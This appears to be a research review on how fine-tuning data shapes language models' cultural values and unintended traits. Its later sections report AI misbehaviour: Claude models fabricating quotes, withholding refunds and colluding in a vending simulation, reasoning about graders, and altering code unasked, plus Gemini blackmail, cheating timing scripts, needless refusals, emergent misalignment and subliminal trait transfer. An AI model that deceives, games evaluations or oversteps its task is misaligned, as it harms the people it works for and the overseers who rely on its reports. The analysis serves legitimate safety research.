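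Many of these studies tell the model whom to imitate, such as a 68-year-old Catholic man from Australia, so strictly speaking they don't measure a default. A model may imitate a culture well without assuming it unprompted. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe earlier work in which five GPT models answered like people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming a country in the prompt brought the later versions closer to that country's answers in 71 to 81 per cent of cases.

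Survey questions also tend to draw neutral replies from chatbots. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this by turning the questions into dilemmas with two options. For example, a question about the importance of religion becomes a decision about workplace policy. These dilemmas are closer to real use, but they still aren't open conversations.

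### Survey answers as training text

In *CultureLLM*, Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024) turned the World Values Survey into training data. For each of nine cultures, defined by language, they paired 50 survey questions on subjects such as migration, security and religion with that culture's average answers. Jordan and Iraq together represented Arabic culture, for example. GPT-4 then rephrased the questions and swapped in synonyms, which added about 500 examples per culture with the original answers. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on one culture's examples cost about six dollars.

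The rephrasing sometimes changed a question's meaning. One WVS statement is about making one's parents proud, but a rephrased version is about bringing them "vanity", and people might well answer the two differently. Such errors may be uncommon, since 50 human raters gave a sample of 100 pairs an average similarity of 4.6 out of 5.

The tests were mostly classification tasks, such as deciding whether a short text is offensive, hateful or spam. Across 59 test sets, the culture-specific models beat GPT-3.5 by 8.1 per cent on average, though Korean showed no clear improvement. In a small open-ended test of 65 questions, Gemini Pro rated the fine-tuned model higher in eight of the nine cultures, by the widest margin in Korean.

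The two tests disagree about Korean, perhaps because the judge rewarded something other than cultural fit. In the examples Li and colleagues print, GPT-3.5 describes several perspectives and calls for respect, while the fine-tuned models give a direct opinion. Training on survey answers teaches a model to take a position, much as training on Alpaca did compared with WildChat, and a judge could give higher scores to answers that take one, whatever it is.

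A year later, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of training to newer open models in *From Surveys to Narratives* and found that survey data alone did little to teach them distinct cultural norms. They trained a separate version of each model for each of ten cultures and tested every version on offensive-language data from all ten. If the training had taught distinct norms, each version should have done best on texts from its own culture, such as the Korean version on Korean texts.

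Their score, C-DIST, divides each version's result on its own culture by the best result any of the ten versions achieved there, then averages the ten ratios. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 0.76 after survey training, so on average a culture's own version did about a quarter worse than the best version. But survey training cut the share of unusable answers from 21.2 to 10.8 per cent. Adilazuarda and colleagues suggest that it mostly taught the models to follow instructions, which could also explain some of the gains in earlier work.

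They then added narrative text from Wikipedia articles about each culture and from NormAd, a collection of everyday situations that illustrate social norms.

| C-DIST | Survey only | Survey and Wikipedia | Survey and NormAd | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Only NormAd made the versions more distinct in all three models, although Adilazuarda and colleagues write that narratives consistently do so. Adding Wikipedia lowered the distinctness score in two models, and combining all three sources never scored higher than the survey alone. NormAd also raised Llama's average F1 classification score (on a scale from 0 to 100) from 29.6 to 40.9, while the other two models' scores changed by less than a point.

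High C-DIST scores are hard to interpret. Ten identical versions of a model would get a perfect score of 1, because each would tie for best on its own culture. Qwen's 0.92 could therefore mean either that its versions learned distinct norms or that they hardly differ. A low score does show that the training failed to specialise the versions.

Ziaei's spread ratio measures flattening more directly, though within countries rather than between them. Ziaei fine-tuned Tulu 3 70B, an open model that was already preference-trained, on 100,000 survey answers from twelve countries, each with a description of the respondent. On six questions left out of training, the model predicted individual answers more accurately after fine-tuning (57.9 per cent, up from 49.7), but its spread ratio fell from 0.64 to 0.50. The ratio was only 0.11 for Nigeria, compared with 0.70 to 0.87 for Western, rich and democratic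 countries. Sampling the answers more randomly barely helped.

A model could reach 52.6 per cent accuracy by always giving each question's most common answer, so part of the gain requires no information about the respondent. Training also moved the model's answers closer to the real distributions overall, but a user relying on the model to learn what Nigerians think would see far more agreement among them than exists.

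Correcting a model's answers for one group can also shift the error to another. Czolgowski and Iyasele compared three models with 63 demographic groups in the United States, Poland and China, then fine-tuned each model on the five groups it matched worst. Fine-tuning the Polish model Bielik on fewer than 1,200 examples reduced the mismatch by 16.8 per cent, and the match improved for all five groups. Its worst matches changed from older Americans to older Chinese people. Some change is inevitable when the worst five improve, but the breakdown by country also suggested that the mismatch had moved rather than disappeared.

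*Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (2025) instead used simulated social conversations as training data. It reports closer agreement with the cultures' values, but it again measured this with WVS questions. Apart from CultureLLM's 65 open questions, all the evidence on survey training comes from survey answers and labels for short texts. This evidence doesn't show whether a model trained on survey data would give a user in Lagos different advice about a family quarrel.

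### How general instruction and preference data shift the default

Most developers never train on survey answers, so their models' cultural defaults come from pretraining and general fine-tuning data. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) examines the effects of fine-tuning in nine models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families, comparing base models with their SFT and preference-trained versions.

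Researchers tested English dialects with transcripts of a game in which one player describes a secret word and the other guesses it. The model read a conversation between American, Indian or Nigerian speakers and had to guess the word. The base models did about equally badly with all three groups, at roughly 5 per cent for Llama and 8 per cent for Mistral. Supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat, a set of chatbot conversations, opened a gap between the groups by raising Mistral's accuracy by 29.3 percentage points for American speakers, 20.3 for Nigerian speakers and 15.2 for Indian speakers. Preference training had a much smaller effect.

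Results in other languages depended on how much of each language was in the data. The supervised fine-tuning data for Tülu 2 was meant to be English, but 13.1 per cent of it was in other languages, and the model's reading comprehension improved in all nine languages tested. UltraChat is 99.9 per cent English, and Zephyr, which was trained on it, got significantly worse at answering questions in six of the nine languages. Tülu 2 also got worse at answering questions in Bengali, which had only 71 examples among about 1.3 million.

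For opinions, Ryan and colleagues used 245 multiple-choice questions that surveys had asked in seven countries. They scored agreement as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, another distance between distributions, which ignores the order of the options. Llama 2 agreed with Americans more than with Jordanians by 0.3 points before fine-tuning and by 4.5 points in the chat version. The American lead over China grew from 1.4 to 3.1 points. The base model agreed with Nigerians more than with Americans by 2.5 points, but the chat version agreed more with Americans by 3.5. The gaps between the United States and Germany or Australia didn't change significantly.

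These shifts are small, but Ryan and colleagues found similar ones in every model family they compared. They can't trace the shifts to particular data, because they used released models that differ in many ways and didn't retrain any. For Llama 2 Chat, they can't even tell which training stage caused the shifts, because Meta didn't release the SFT version.

Ryan and colleagues also found a case where a reward model's strong cultural bias had no visible effect on the language model trained with it. Starling's reward model ranked countries much as Americans do in opinion polls, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.93, but the language model ranked them almost exactly as its base model had. They suggest that questions about countries rarely came up during preference training, which would explain why the language model didn't pick up the reward model's ranking.

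Ziaei ran a comparable test on a larger and newer model, Llama 3.1 70B, at each stage of its development into Tulu 3. SFT cut the spread ratio from 1.22 to 0.59 and raised accuracy by less than a point. The later stages left the ratio at about 0.6, and a gap opened between Western countries and the rest. Some of the base model's spread was probably noise, since its answers varied more than people's do. But the unnormalised Wasserstein distance from people's answers also grew, from 0.52 to 0.71, so SFT must have removed more than noise. The study supports the earlier finding that SFT matters more than preference training, although Ziaei, unlike Ryan and colleagues, told the models whom to imitate.

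One possible cause is that post-training data contains little about culture. For *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label 5.6 million examples. They found cultural content in 65 per cent of a multilingual pretraining corpus, 12 per cent of Olmo 3's SFT prompts, 18 per cent of UltraFeedback and under 1 per cent of a reasoning dataset. They describe a decline at every stage, although the share in UltraFeedback is higher than in the SFT prompts. The pretraining figure is hard to compare with the rest because they sampled most of the corpus's 80 languages equally, which gives smaller languages far more weight than they have in the corpus.

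Sahu and colleagues trained a small multilingual model further on only the cultural part of a translated SFT dataset. Its accuracy on questions about social norms rose by just 0.2 points, and its accuracy in mathematics fell by 5. In another experiment, they kept the whole dataset and labelled the examples with information such as country and subject. Compared with the same data without labels, this raised accuracy by 8 points on social norms and 6 on a test of social bias, but lowered it by 1 on a test of everyday cultural knowledge. This comparison is unusually clean because the underlying examples are identical. However, the tests measure what a model knows about named cultures, not which culture it assumes when none is named.

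### Preference data from a wider pool of people

Recruiting annotators elsewhere seems like the natural remedy when the people who label preference data come mostly from one culture. PRISM, the source of V-PRISM's questions, has 1,500 annotators, compared with 115 for HH-RLHF, but 99 per cent of its comparisons are in English. Community Alignment, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues built at Meta, has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and annotators explained their choices in 44 per cent of them all.

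Before collecting the dataset, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel plans, and chose among four responses. Two represented opposite ends of a value axis, the third took a balanced position, and the fourth was an ordinary answer from Llama 3.3 70B. Preferences differed widely within every country. The researchers then had 21 models answer the same requests freely and used GPT-4o to judge the values in the answers. In English, nearly all the models gave secular-rational and self-expressive answers, a position that covered only 41 per cent of people's preferences. Some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi.

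This is some of the best evidence on cultural defaults, because the models wrote open-ended answers without being told to imitate anyone. But it covers only finished models, so it can't show which dataset or training stage produced the default.

The uniformity of models' responses is a problem for preference data because annotators can choose only among the responses they are shown, which language models write. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four responses to a request from one model in the usual way, on average only 15 per cent of the sets contained a traditional response and 30 per cent a survival-oriented one. When they asked the model to write four responses with diverse values all at once, these figures rose to 60 and 53 per cent.

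To find out whether this affects training, they built three datasets from PRISM's prompts. The first used PRISM's original responses from 21 models, the second used ordinary samples from a single Llama model, and the third used sets of responses that the same Llama model had written to be diverse. In place of human annotators, GPT-4o always chose the response closest to a target value, such as traditional values. Training on either of the first two datasets barely changed the models. GPT-4o preferred their answers after training to their answers before it only about half the time, the rate expected by chance. After SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning on the third dataset, it preferred the new answers about 70 to 90 per cent of the time.

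GPT-4o both chose the training labels and judged the results, so the win rates may partly reflect how GPT-4o classifies answers as traditional. That can't explain the difference between the datasets, because GPT-4o judged the results for all three. The value gap in the ordinary datasets was too small, and recruiting different annotators would not have widened it.

None of these training runs used Community Alignment itself or PRISM's human choices. Community Alignment records how people in five countries disagree, and its responses are varied enough that a model could probably learn from those disagreements. That work did not test whether training on Community Alignment would make a model's default less secular or less American.

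### The same harmless data in nine languages

A model's default also depends on the language of the prompt. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, gave seven open models the Political Compass Test in 14 languages. The social scores of Aya Expanse 32B differed significantly in 53 of the 91 language pairs. The smaller Aya Expanse 8B scored in the authoritarian right quadrant in Turkish, whereas most models leaned libertarian left in English. Missing answers may explain some of the differences, since Llama 3.1 8B gave far more unusable replies in Russian than in English. Gurgurov and colleagues did no fine-tuning, so their results can't be linked to particular data.

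In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) varied the language of the training data. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 English prompts and responses, checked that none touched on safety, and had the same model translate them into eight languages. The content of the resulting dataset, Multilingual-Benign-Tune, is almost the same in every language, so the English version serves as a control for the effect of language. The researchers fine-tuned six small models separately on each language, with three seeds per language, and measured how often the models complied with 440 harmful requests.

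| Compliance with harmful requests in English | Before | After English data | After Portuguese data | After Hindi data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 30.2% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34.5% | 38.4% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.2% | 69.8% | 72.5% | 36.5% |

In Gemma, most of the increase came from fine-tuning itself, because the English data alone more than doubled compliance. In Llama, the English data added only 4 points, and Portuguese and Hindi added about 15. Qwen's compliance fell, but it also complied less with harmless requests, so it may have become worse at answering.

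No language was consistently riskier than another. With a gentler training setting, Portuguese data raised Gemma's compliance to 36.8 per cent, while English data raised it to 44.1 per cent. Translation quality also varied. Reviewers judged 17 per cent of the Irish examples they checked inaccurate, compared with at most 2 per cent in any other language.

The language of the test mattered as much as the language of the training data. Gemma 3 4B hardly changed in English after training on English data, and generally became more cautious in English after training on the other languages. But the version trained on Portuguese complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as the original model had. A developer who tested it only in English would have missed this increase.

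Hawkins and colleagues measured refusals, not cultural values, so their study doesn't show that Portuguese data makes a model's outlook more Brazilian. But refusals affect both V-PRISM scores and value rankings, so a shift in refusals that appears only in Portuguese could look like value drift in a Portuguese test while an English test showed none.

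## What happened when Anthropic and Google looked for the training data at fault

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose a dataset and then measured what it changed. Developers of commercial models usually have to work backwards from an unwanted behaviour in a finished model to the part of a very large training mix that produced it. In 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both published accounts of such searches.

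### Business training and dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the previous model, Opus 4.7, was trained on business skills and on robustness against adversarial agents. Anthropic found that this training had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and removed it for Opus 4.8.

The behaviour appeared in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation run by the company Andon Labs. A model receives $500 and manages a vending-machine business for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates with them by email, orders stock and sets prices. Its score is its final bank balance. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run rival machines. Opus 4.7 invented competing quotes to push suppliers' prices down, paid none of the hundreds of refunds that customers requested, and joined price cartels.

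The instructions tell the model to do whatever it takes to maximise its balance. This encourages ruthlessness, and some people see lying in the test as no worse than bluffing in a game, but a model can follow the instructions without lying. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 quoted real prices and paid its refunds, and still earned more than Opus 4.7 in the Arena.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that testing found none of the earlier deception or power-seeking in Opus 4.8 except price-fixing, which was less frequent than before. Anthropic's summary is slightly more generous, since it mentions no clear instances of concerning behaviour. In one run, Opus 4.8 considered whether its agreement with competitors amounted to collusion, then went ahead and raised its main drink prices by about 34 per cent.

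Opus 4.8 was also much worse at running a shop. Andon Labs found that it sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". Opus 4.7 negotiated supplier prices about half as high as those Opus 4.8 accepted. Opus 4.8 also left its vending machine mostly empty and kept the price of a Coke well above its competitors' even after sales stopped.

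It is less clear how much of this results from removing the training. With the reasoning setting at its maximum, Opus 4.8 finished with $2,992, 73 per cent less than Opus 4.7's $10,937. One setting lower, it finished with $5,787, 27 per cent less than Opus 4.7's $7,971. At the maximum setting, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7. Andon Labs suggests that this filled its memory faster and forced it to condense its records more often, so it forgot more. Leaving the machine empty looks more like a memory problem than a loss of business training, but falling for scams is what one would expect from a model that no longer trains against adversarial agents.

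### Removing data between releases is not an ablation

Anthropic does not report how much training it removed, how much that training affected dishonesty, or how otherwise identical models compare with and without it. It refers to "training environments", which usually means reinforcement learning tasks, so the material may not have been a dataset of example responses.

Without a matched comparison, the difference between the two releases combines several causes. If $B$ is how often a model behaves dishonestly, then

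$$B_{4.7} - B_{4.8} = \text{effect of the removed training} + \text{effect of all other changes}$$

A clean data ablation would retrain Opus 4.7 without the business training, keeping the starting point, the settings and the rest of the training mix the same. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Opus 4.7 lies in 40 per cent of its negotiations and Opus 4.8 in 5 per cent. If the retrained copy lied in 30 per cent, the business training would account for 10 points of the 35-point difference, whereas a rate of 6 per cent would mean it accounted for nearly all of it. The published results are compatible with either result. Anthropic says it investigates how individual training environments affect alignment, so it may have run such a comparison internally.

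The second term probably isn't zero. Opus 4.8 also became more honest in areas far from business. Anthropic measured a tenfold reduction in overconfidence relative to Opus 4.7 on one test, and on another, Opus 4.8 was the first Claude model that never misreported flawed results. The business training may have harmed honesty that broadly, but other changes in training are at least as plausible an explanation. Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model, had also lied in Vending-Bench, so either they had similar training or the behaviour has other sources.

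The results may also be confounded by the model's suspicion that it is being tested. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 often recognised that it was in a simulation, and that it seemed to turn down unethical moves to avoid a penalty. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had given ethical reasons instead. Anthropic found that in about one training episode in a thousand, Opus 4.8 reasoned about what a grader would reward instead of what the task asked for. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, its behaviour in their evaluations changed only modestly. This is somewhat reassuring, but they don't report doing the same in Vending-Bench.

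The improvement did not last in later models. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a competing distributor's lower quote and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies. Opus 5, from July 2026, also fabricated quotes and broke 11 truces with competitors, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Anthropic had said it was working on new training to restore business ability without the dishonesty. The public evidence doesn't show whether either model received that training, so the relapse can't be attributed to it.

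Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports that Opus 5 deceived users less than Opus 4.8 did in the company's own audit. This seems to conflict with the Vending-Bench finding, but both can be right because they involve deception of different people, a difference that a single honesty score would hide. The audit measures deception of the people the model is working for, whereas most of the lies in Vending-Bench are told to suppliers and competitors on the owner's behalf.

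Anthropic also looks for problems by reviewing what a model does during reinforcement learning. For Opus 5, it used an earlier Claude model to summarise about 1.5 million training episodes. The clearest concern was that the model confidently gave answers its reasoning didn't support. Given a puzzle about folding a cube, for example, it guessed B because the puzzle looked familiar, then described an analysis it hadn't done. This kind of review can show where a behaviour occurs, but not that training caused it. In another episode, the model changed a user's code when asked only for an explanation, and the episode earned no reward.

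### Gemini with supervised fine-tuning alone

Google DeepMind first narrowed the search to a training stage. In the experiment mentioned earlier, versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) behaved much like the production models.

The similarity held in all four kinds of test that Google DeepMind used. One posed dilemmas in which the model could make a misaligned choice. Another measured refusals of harmless requests and unsafe answers to harmful ones. A third measured how often the model cheated against the timing script when told to speed up a program. The last used automated checks on the models' replies to 50,000 anonymised user prompts, though many of the problems it flagged were probably false alarms.

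This ablation removes whole training stages. It is cleaner than a comparison of releases because both versions of each model share the same pretraining. It shows that reinforcement learning adds little to these behaviours once SFT is done, but it can't separate the effects of SFT from those of pretraining, since both versions went through the two stages. Reinforcement learning could still matter indirectly if the SFT responses come from an earlier model that acquired its habits through reinforcement learning.

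### Why filtering did not remove Gemini's traits

If SFT produces an unwanted trait, the obvious remedy is to delete the examples that display it. In a follow-up, Google DeepMind reports that this often works surprisingly poorly. The researchers studied three traits that Gemini has after SFT alone:

- Negative emotion. They told the model repeatedly that it was wrong and had another model rate the emotion in its replies from 0 to 10.
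- Date confusion. They asked for summaries of 800 documents dated 2026 and counted how often the model doubted that it really was 2026.
- Blackmail. They used a highly contrived scenario in which the model, acting as an agent, has an opportunity to blackmail someone.

To find the source, they compared Gemini's training with that of Olmo 3, which doesn't show these traits after SFT. They took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's SFT data and paired them with four sets of responses: the originals, which came from two other open models, and new ones by Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. They then trained the pretrained-only Gemini 3 Flash on each set. Keeping the prompts fixed while changing which model writes the responses is half of the crossed design that would separate WildChat's subject matter from GPT-3.5's influence.

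Date confusion and blackmail persisted after training on Gemini's responses but not on Olmo's original ones. The scores of models trained on Kimi's and GLM's responses also tended to follow their teachers' scores, but students showed less date confusion and more blackmail than their teachers. Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the researchers switched to Olmo's prompts, and the choice of teacher made little difference.

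Google DeepMind started with seven hypotheses about why filtering fails. The results count against several of them, at least for date confusion and blackmail.

| Hypothesis | Why filtering would fail | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Simple generalisation | Mild examples of the trait escape the filter | Still open |
| Subliminal learning | Unrelated data carries the trait between models with the same initial parameters | Unlikely, because teacher and student started from different parameters |
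| Persona from pretraining | SFT tells the model it is Gemini, and it adopts what it already knows about Gemini | A simple version is unlikely, because the three traits behaved differently |
| Persona from post-training | The remaining responses still suggest an assistant with the trait | Still open, with mild support |
| Underspecification | The prompts never show what to do in the test situation, so the model falls back on pretraining | Doesn't explain date confusion or blackmail; possible for negative emotion |
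| Bad prompts | Certain prompts cause the trait whatever the responses | Doesn't explain date confusion or blackmail; possible for negative emotion |
| Fixed by pretraining | No SFT data could remove the trait | Ruled out for date confusion and blackmail; pretraining may contribute to negative emotion |

The support for a post-training persona comes from randomly mixing the two sets of responses. Date confusion rose steadily with the share written by Gemini, as if each response added a little evidence about what kind of assistant the model should be. But simple generalisation would predict much the same curve, so this result does little to distinguish between the two explanations.

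Olmo may avoid blackmail only because it lacks the ability, since it almost never noticed the opportunity. Gemini trained on Olmo's data noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than Gemini trained on the other datasets, and it was the least likely to blackmail when it noticed. Olmo's responses therefore seem to have changed how inclined Gemini was to blackmail, as well as how often it noticed the opportunity.

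### Replacing responses worked where deleting them failed

The researchers then looked for smaller groups of prompts that affected date confusion or blackmail. For date confusion, they picked the 734 prompts where either response mentioned a date, and for blackmail, the 540 where either response involved role-play. They swapped or deleted the responses in these groups and retrained.

| The small group of prompts | All other prompts | Trait after training |
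|---|---|---|
| Gemini's responses | Olmo's responses | Present |
| Olmo's responses | Gemini's responses | Absent |
| Deleted | Gemini's responses | Present |
| Deleted | Olmo's responses | Absent |

The third row shows that deleting the small group does not remove the trait. A developer who saw only the first two rows would reasonably expect it to, because those rows suggest that the group controls the trait.

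Replacement and deletion leave the model with different examples to learn from. A replacement response shows another way to handle a date. Deletion removes the bad example without supplying a good one, so the model has to extrapolate from the 9,266 remaining responses, all by a writer with the trait. Google DeepMind describes neighbouring behaviour as leaking in to fill the gap, and saw the same thing after filtering Gemini's own SFT data for negative emotion.

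Filtering for values has the same problem. Training on Graham and colleagues' economics answers changed GPT-4.1's views on criminal justice, but the answers never mentioned that subject, so a filter for it would have found nothing to delete. A filter that removed every answer on tax would still leave any slant in the answers on wages or trade. Writing balanced replacements takes more work than deleting answers, but on this evidence it is more likely to work.

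The evidence that role-play data causes blackmail is weaker than the evidence that prompts with dates cause date confusion. Google DeepMind interprets Gemini's blackmail as a result of its tendency to play along with a scenario. Yet almost every group of prompts the researchers tried affected the blackmail rate, including 89 prompts from a safety dataset on which one of the models had refused. Using Gemini's responses for those prompts, which made up less than 1 per cent of the training mix, raised the rate. Because so many unrelated groups had an effect, the effect of the role-play group is weak evidence that role-play in particular is responsible. Date confusion, by contrast, changed more than expected only with the prompts that contained dates.

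All of these swaps used Olmo's prompts. The researchers have not yet replaced responses in Gemini's own mixture, where a developer would want to apply the method, so any claim about the method's effect on a production model is still an extrapolation.

The swaps also show a limit of data ablation in general. Suppose two datasets can each, on their own, teach a model to lecture users about alcohol. Removing only one would change nothing, but removing both would end the lectures. So when removing a dataset has no effect, that dataset may still teach the behavior. The same problem affects data attribution methods that estimate the effect of removing a few examples.

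### Habits tied to one block of data

Deleting training examples can remove a behaviour when it depends on a narrow, identifiable block of them. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studies unintended behaviours of this kind. Developers assemble fine-tuning data from many blocks, each meant to teach one behaviour. If the prompts in a block share an incidental feature, such as formal vocabulary, the model may learn to produce the behaviour whenever a prompt has that feature. For example, when asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13.

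To find such failures, Murray and colleagues built a search tool called SURF. It starts from a written description of a failure, such as contradicting a user who is right. A language model writes 360 prompts, each combining up to five attributes drawn from a large list, such as "the query is in Russian". A judge scores the target model's replies from 0 to 100, and the tool gives each attribute $a$ the weight

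$$w(a) = \sum_j s_j \cdot \mathbf{1}[a \in A_j]$$

where $s_j$ is the score of the $j$-th prompt among the worst failures so far, $A_j$ is the set of attributes used to write it, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if $a$ is in that set and 0 otherwise. Attributes that keep turning up in bad failures gain weight and appear more often in the next round.

In commercial models from late 2025, needless refusals and contradictions were the easiest failures to find. All 75 final prompts drew an unwarranted refusal from both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, but only about 1 per cent did from Claude Opus 4.5. These figures measure how easily a search finds failures, not how common they are in ordinary use. When the researchers reworded the worst prompts 20 times and sampled 100 replies to each version, the failure usually recurred in tens of per cent of replies, so these weren't one-off accidents.

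The companies don't publish their training data, so Murray and colleagues traced causes in Tülu 3, a model whose training data is public. Their second tool, TURF, uses a language model to describe every training prompt and response in short phrases. For a given failure, TURF finds the 1,000 response descriptions closest to the problematic part of the model's reply, then counts the features that recur in the prompts paired with those responses.

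| Feature of the prompt | What Tülu 3 does | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Formal words such as "elucidate" | Writes code nobody requested | "Elucidate" appears about 2,000 times, 85% of them in one coding dataset |
| A question about who made an AI model | Sometimes credits its own developer, Ai2, with other companies' models | 220 prompts about Tülu 3's identity, among 940,000 examples |
| Mathematics formatted in LaTeX | Invents the output of a software tool it doesn't have | A mathematics dataset with LaTeX in 23% of prompts, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics sets |
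| "When did X invent Y?" | Denies true attributions | About 250 examples that correct false ones |

The identity prompts influenced the model even though they make up only about 0.02 per cent of the data. A dataset's share of the mix is evidently a poor guide to its influence when nothing else in the mix covers the same subject.

Murray and colleagues also tested whether surface features alone could lower scores. They rewrote 1,500 reasoning questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction tasks. Those tasks ask for one-word answers, but the rewritten questions did not. Tülu 3's responses still became 70 per cent shorter, and its accuracy fell by 14 per cent. Qwen2 7B, the control, barely changed on the same questions. Values tests are open to the same problem. If fine-tuning teaches a model to contradict any statement in a certain format, its answers to a questionnaire in that format will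 suggest new opinions that it doesn't express anywhere else.

### A controlled test with false inventions

The evidence linking the invention questions to their source comes closest to a clean ablation. CoCoNot, a Tülu 3 dataset, contains about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back against users. About 250 of them ask questions like "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", and the responses explain that he didn't. Tülu 3 learned to correct the user whenever a question had this form, so it wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod.

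Murray and colleagues trained several models, varying the number of these false-premise examples and the number of matching true-premise questions with correct answers. The models denied true facts less often when the researchers removed the false-premise examples, and also when they kept them and added true-premise ones. Removing all of CoCoNot lowered the general rate of denial further, so the narrow habit depended partly on a broader tendency to contradict. Every version of the model still rejected more than 90 per cent of false attributions.

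The rest of the training mix stayed the same, so these changes can be attributed to the examples, whereas the change from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 can't be attributed to business training in the same way. Varying the number of examples also gives stronger evidence than comparing a single run with them to one without. The repair left the intended skill mostly intact, while Opus 4.8 became easier to cheat.

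Deletion worked here but not for Gemini's date confusion, probably because the invention questions have a fixed form and the researchers knew which examples caused the problem, whereas responses throughout the teacher's output appear to have supported Gemini's doubts about the date. Adding correct examples helped in Tülu 3, much as replacing responses did in Gemini, so a developer who doesn't know how widely a trait is spread through the data has reason to try adding or replacing examples before deletion.

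The ablations cover only SFT, and later training can weaken or strengthen the effects of SFT. Tülu 3 still invented tool output after reinforcement learning on mathematics, even though that training rewarded correct answers and the invented output was often wrong. In Murray and colleagues' preliminary tests, the direction of such effects seemed to stay the same through reinforcement learning, but their size was hard to predict.

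## Broad changes from insecure code, old bird names and lists of numbers

Tülu 3 wrongly denied inventions when a question had the same form as its training examples. Fine-tuning can also change a model's answers to questions that look nothing like the training data. Three experiments show this using code with security holes, outdated bird names, and lists of numbers. In each successive experiment, the effect is harder to guess from the training data.

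### Insecure code

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. It then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about subjects unrelated to programming. They used the term emergent misalignment for this effect, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model harmful more generally. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected. On 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was only 6 per cent, which is the better guide to how far the change spread.

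The control run used almost the same code, but the user asked for it as material for a security course. The model trained on this data showed little of the broad misalignment, so the code itself can't explain the effect. The two datasets differ in the assistant's apparent intent, since slipping a vulnerability into someone's program is harmful, while supplying a teaching example is not.

Nadaf repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and did not find the same contrast. Before fine-tuning, the model gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions. Copies trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, and copies trained on the teaching version did so 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time. Without the teaching control, the insecure-code result would have looked like a weak replication.

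Nadaf did find a difference with a more sensitive measure, which compared the probabilities of prewritten misaligned and aligned answers. The first training step on insecure code favoured the misaligned answers more than the first step on the teaching version did, but the difference was only about 7 per cent of the movement that the two datasets had in common. In this model, the apparent intent of the code had an effect too small to show in the model's own answers.

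It is also unclear how easily emergent misalignment can be undone. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data, even on an unrelated subject, can reverse it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found the same quick recovery, but traced most of it to a difference in response length between its harmful and harmless examples. With the lengths matched, the models could be misaligned and realigned repeatedly. This shows how much a mismatch in length can distort a comparison, though it doesn't refute OpenAI's result.

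### Bird names from the nineteenth century

In the second experiment, called "Weird Generalization", Betley and colleagues trained a model to give bird names from the 19th century. The model then acted as if it were from the 19th century in general, according to *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*.

Nothing in the bird-name data is harmful, and the old names were once correct. The examples have only their period in common. A developer who checked each answer for errors might correct the names, but would have little reason to expect the model to get the year wrong. The economics answers that shifted GPT-4.1's views on criminal justice had a similar effect, although their slant was easier to see.

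*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), which describes a large collection of datasets with hidden effects, includes an 81-question test for this persona, with questions such as what year it is and where a seriously ill person should go. A model shows the persona if it answers as someone from the period would, for example by mentioning telegraphs or Queen Victoria, instead of as a present-day assistant. The date questions are the most direct, but the medical ones matter more in practice because a user might act on the answers.

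### Lists of numbers

In the third experiment, no reader could find the effect in the data. Cloud and colleagues discovered that a model can pass a preference to another model through text that has nothing to do with it, which they called subliminal learning. The procedure has four steps:

1. A system prompt tells a teacher model that it loves, say, owls.
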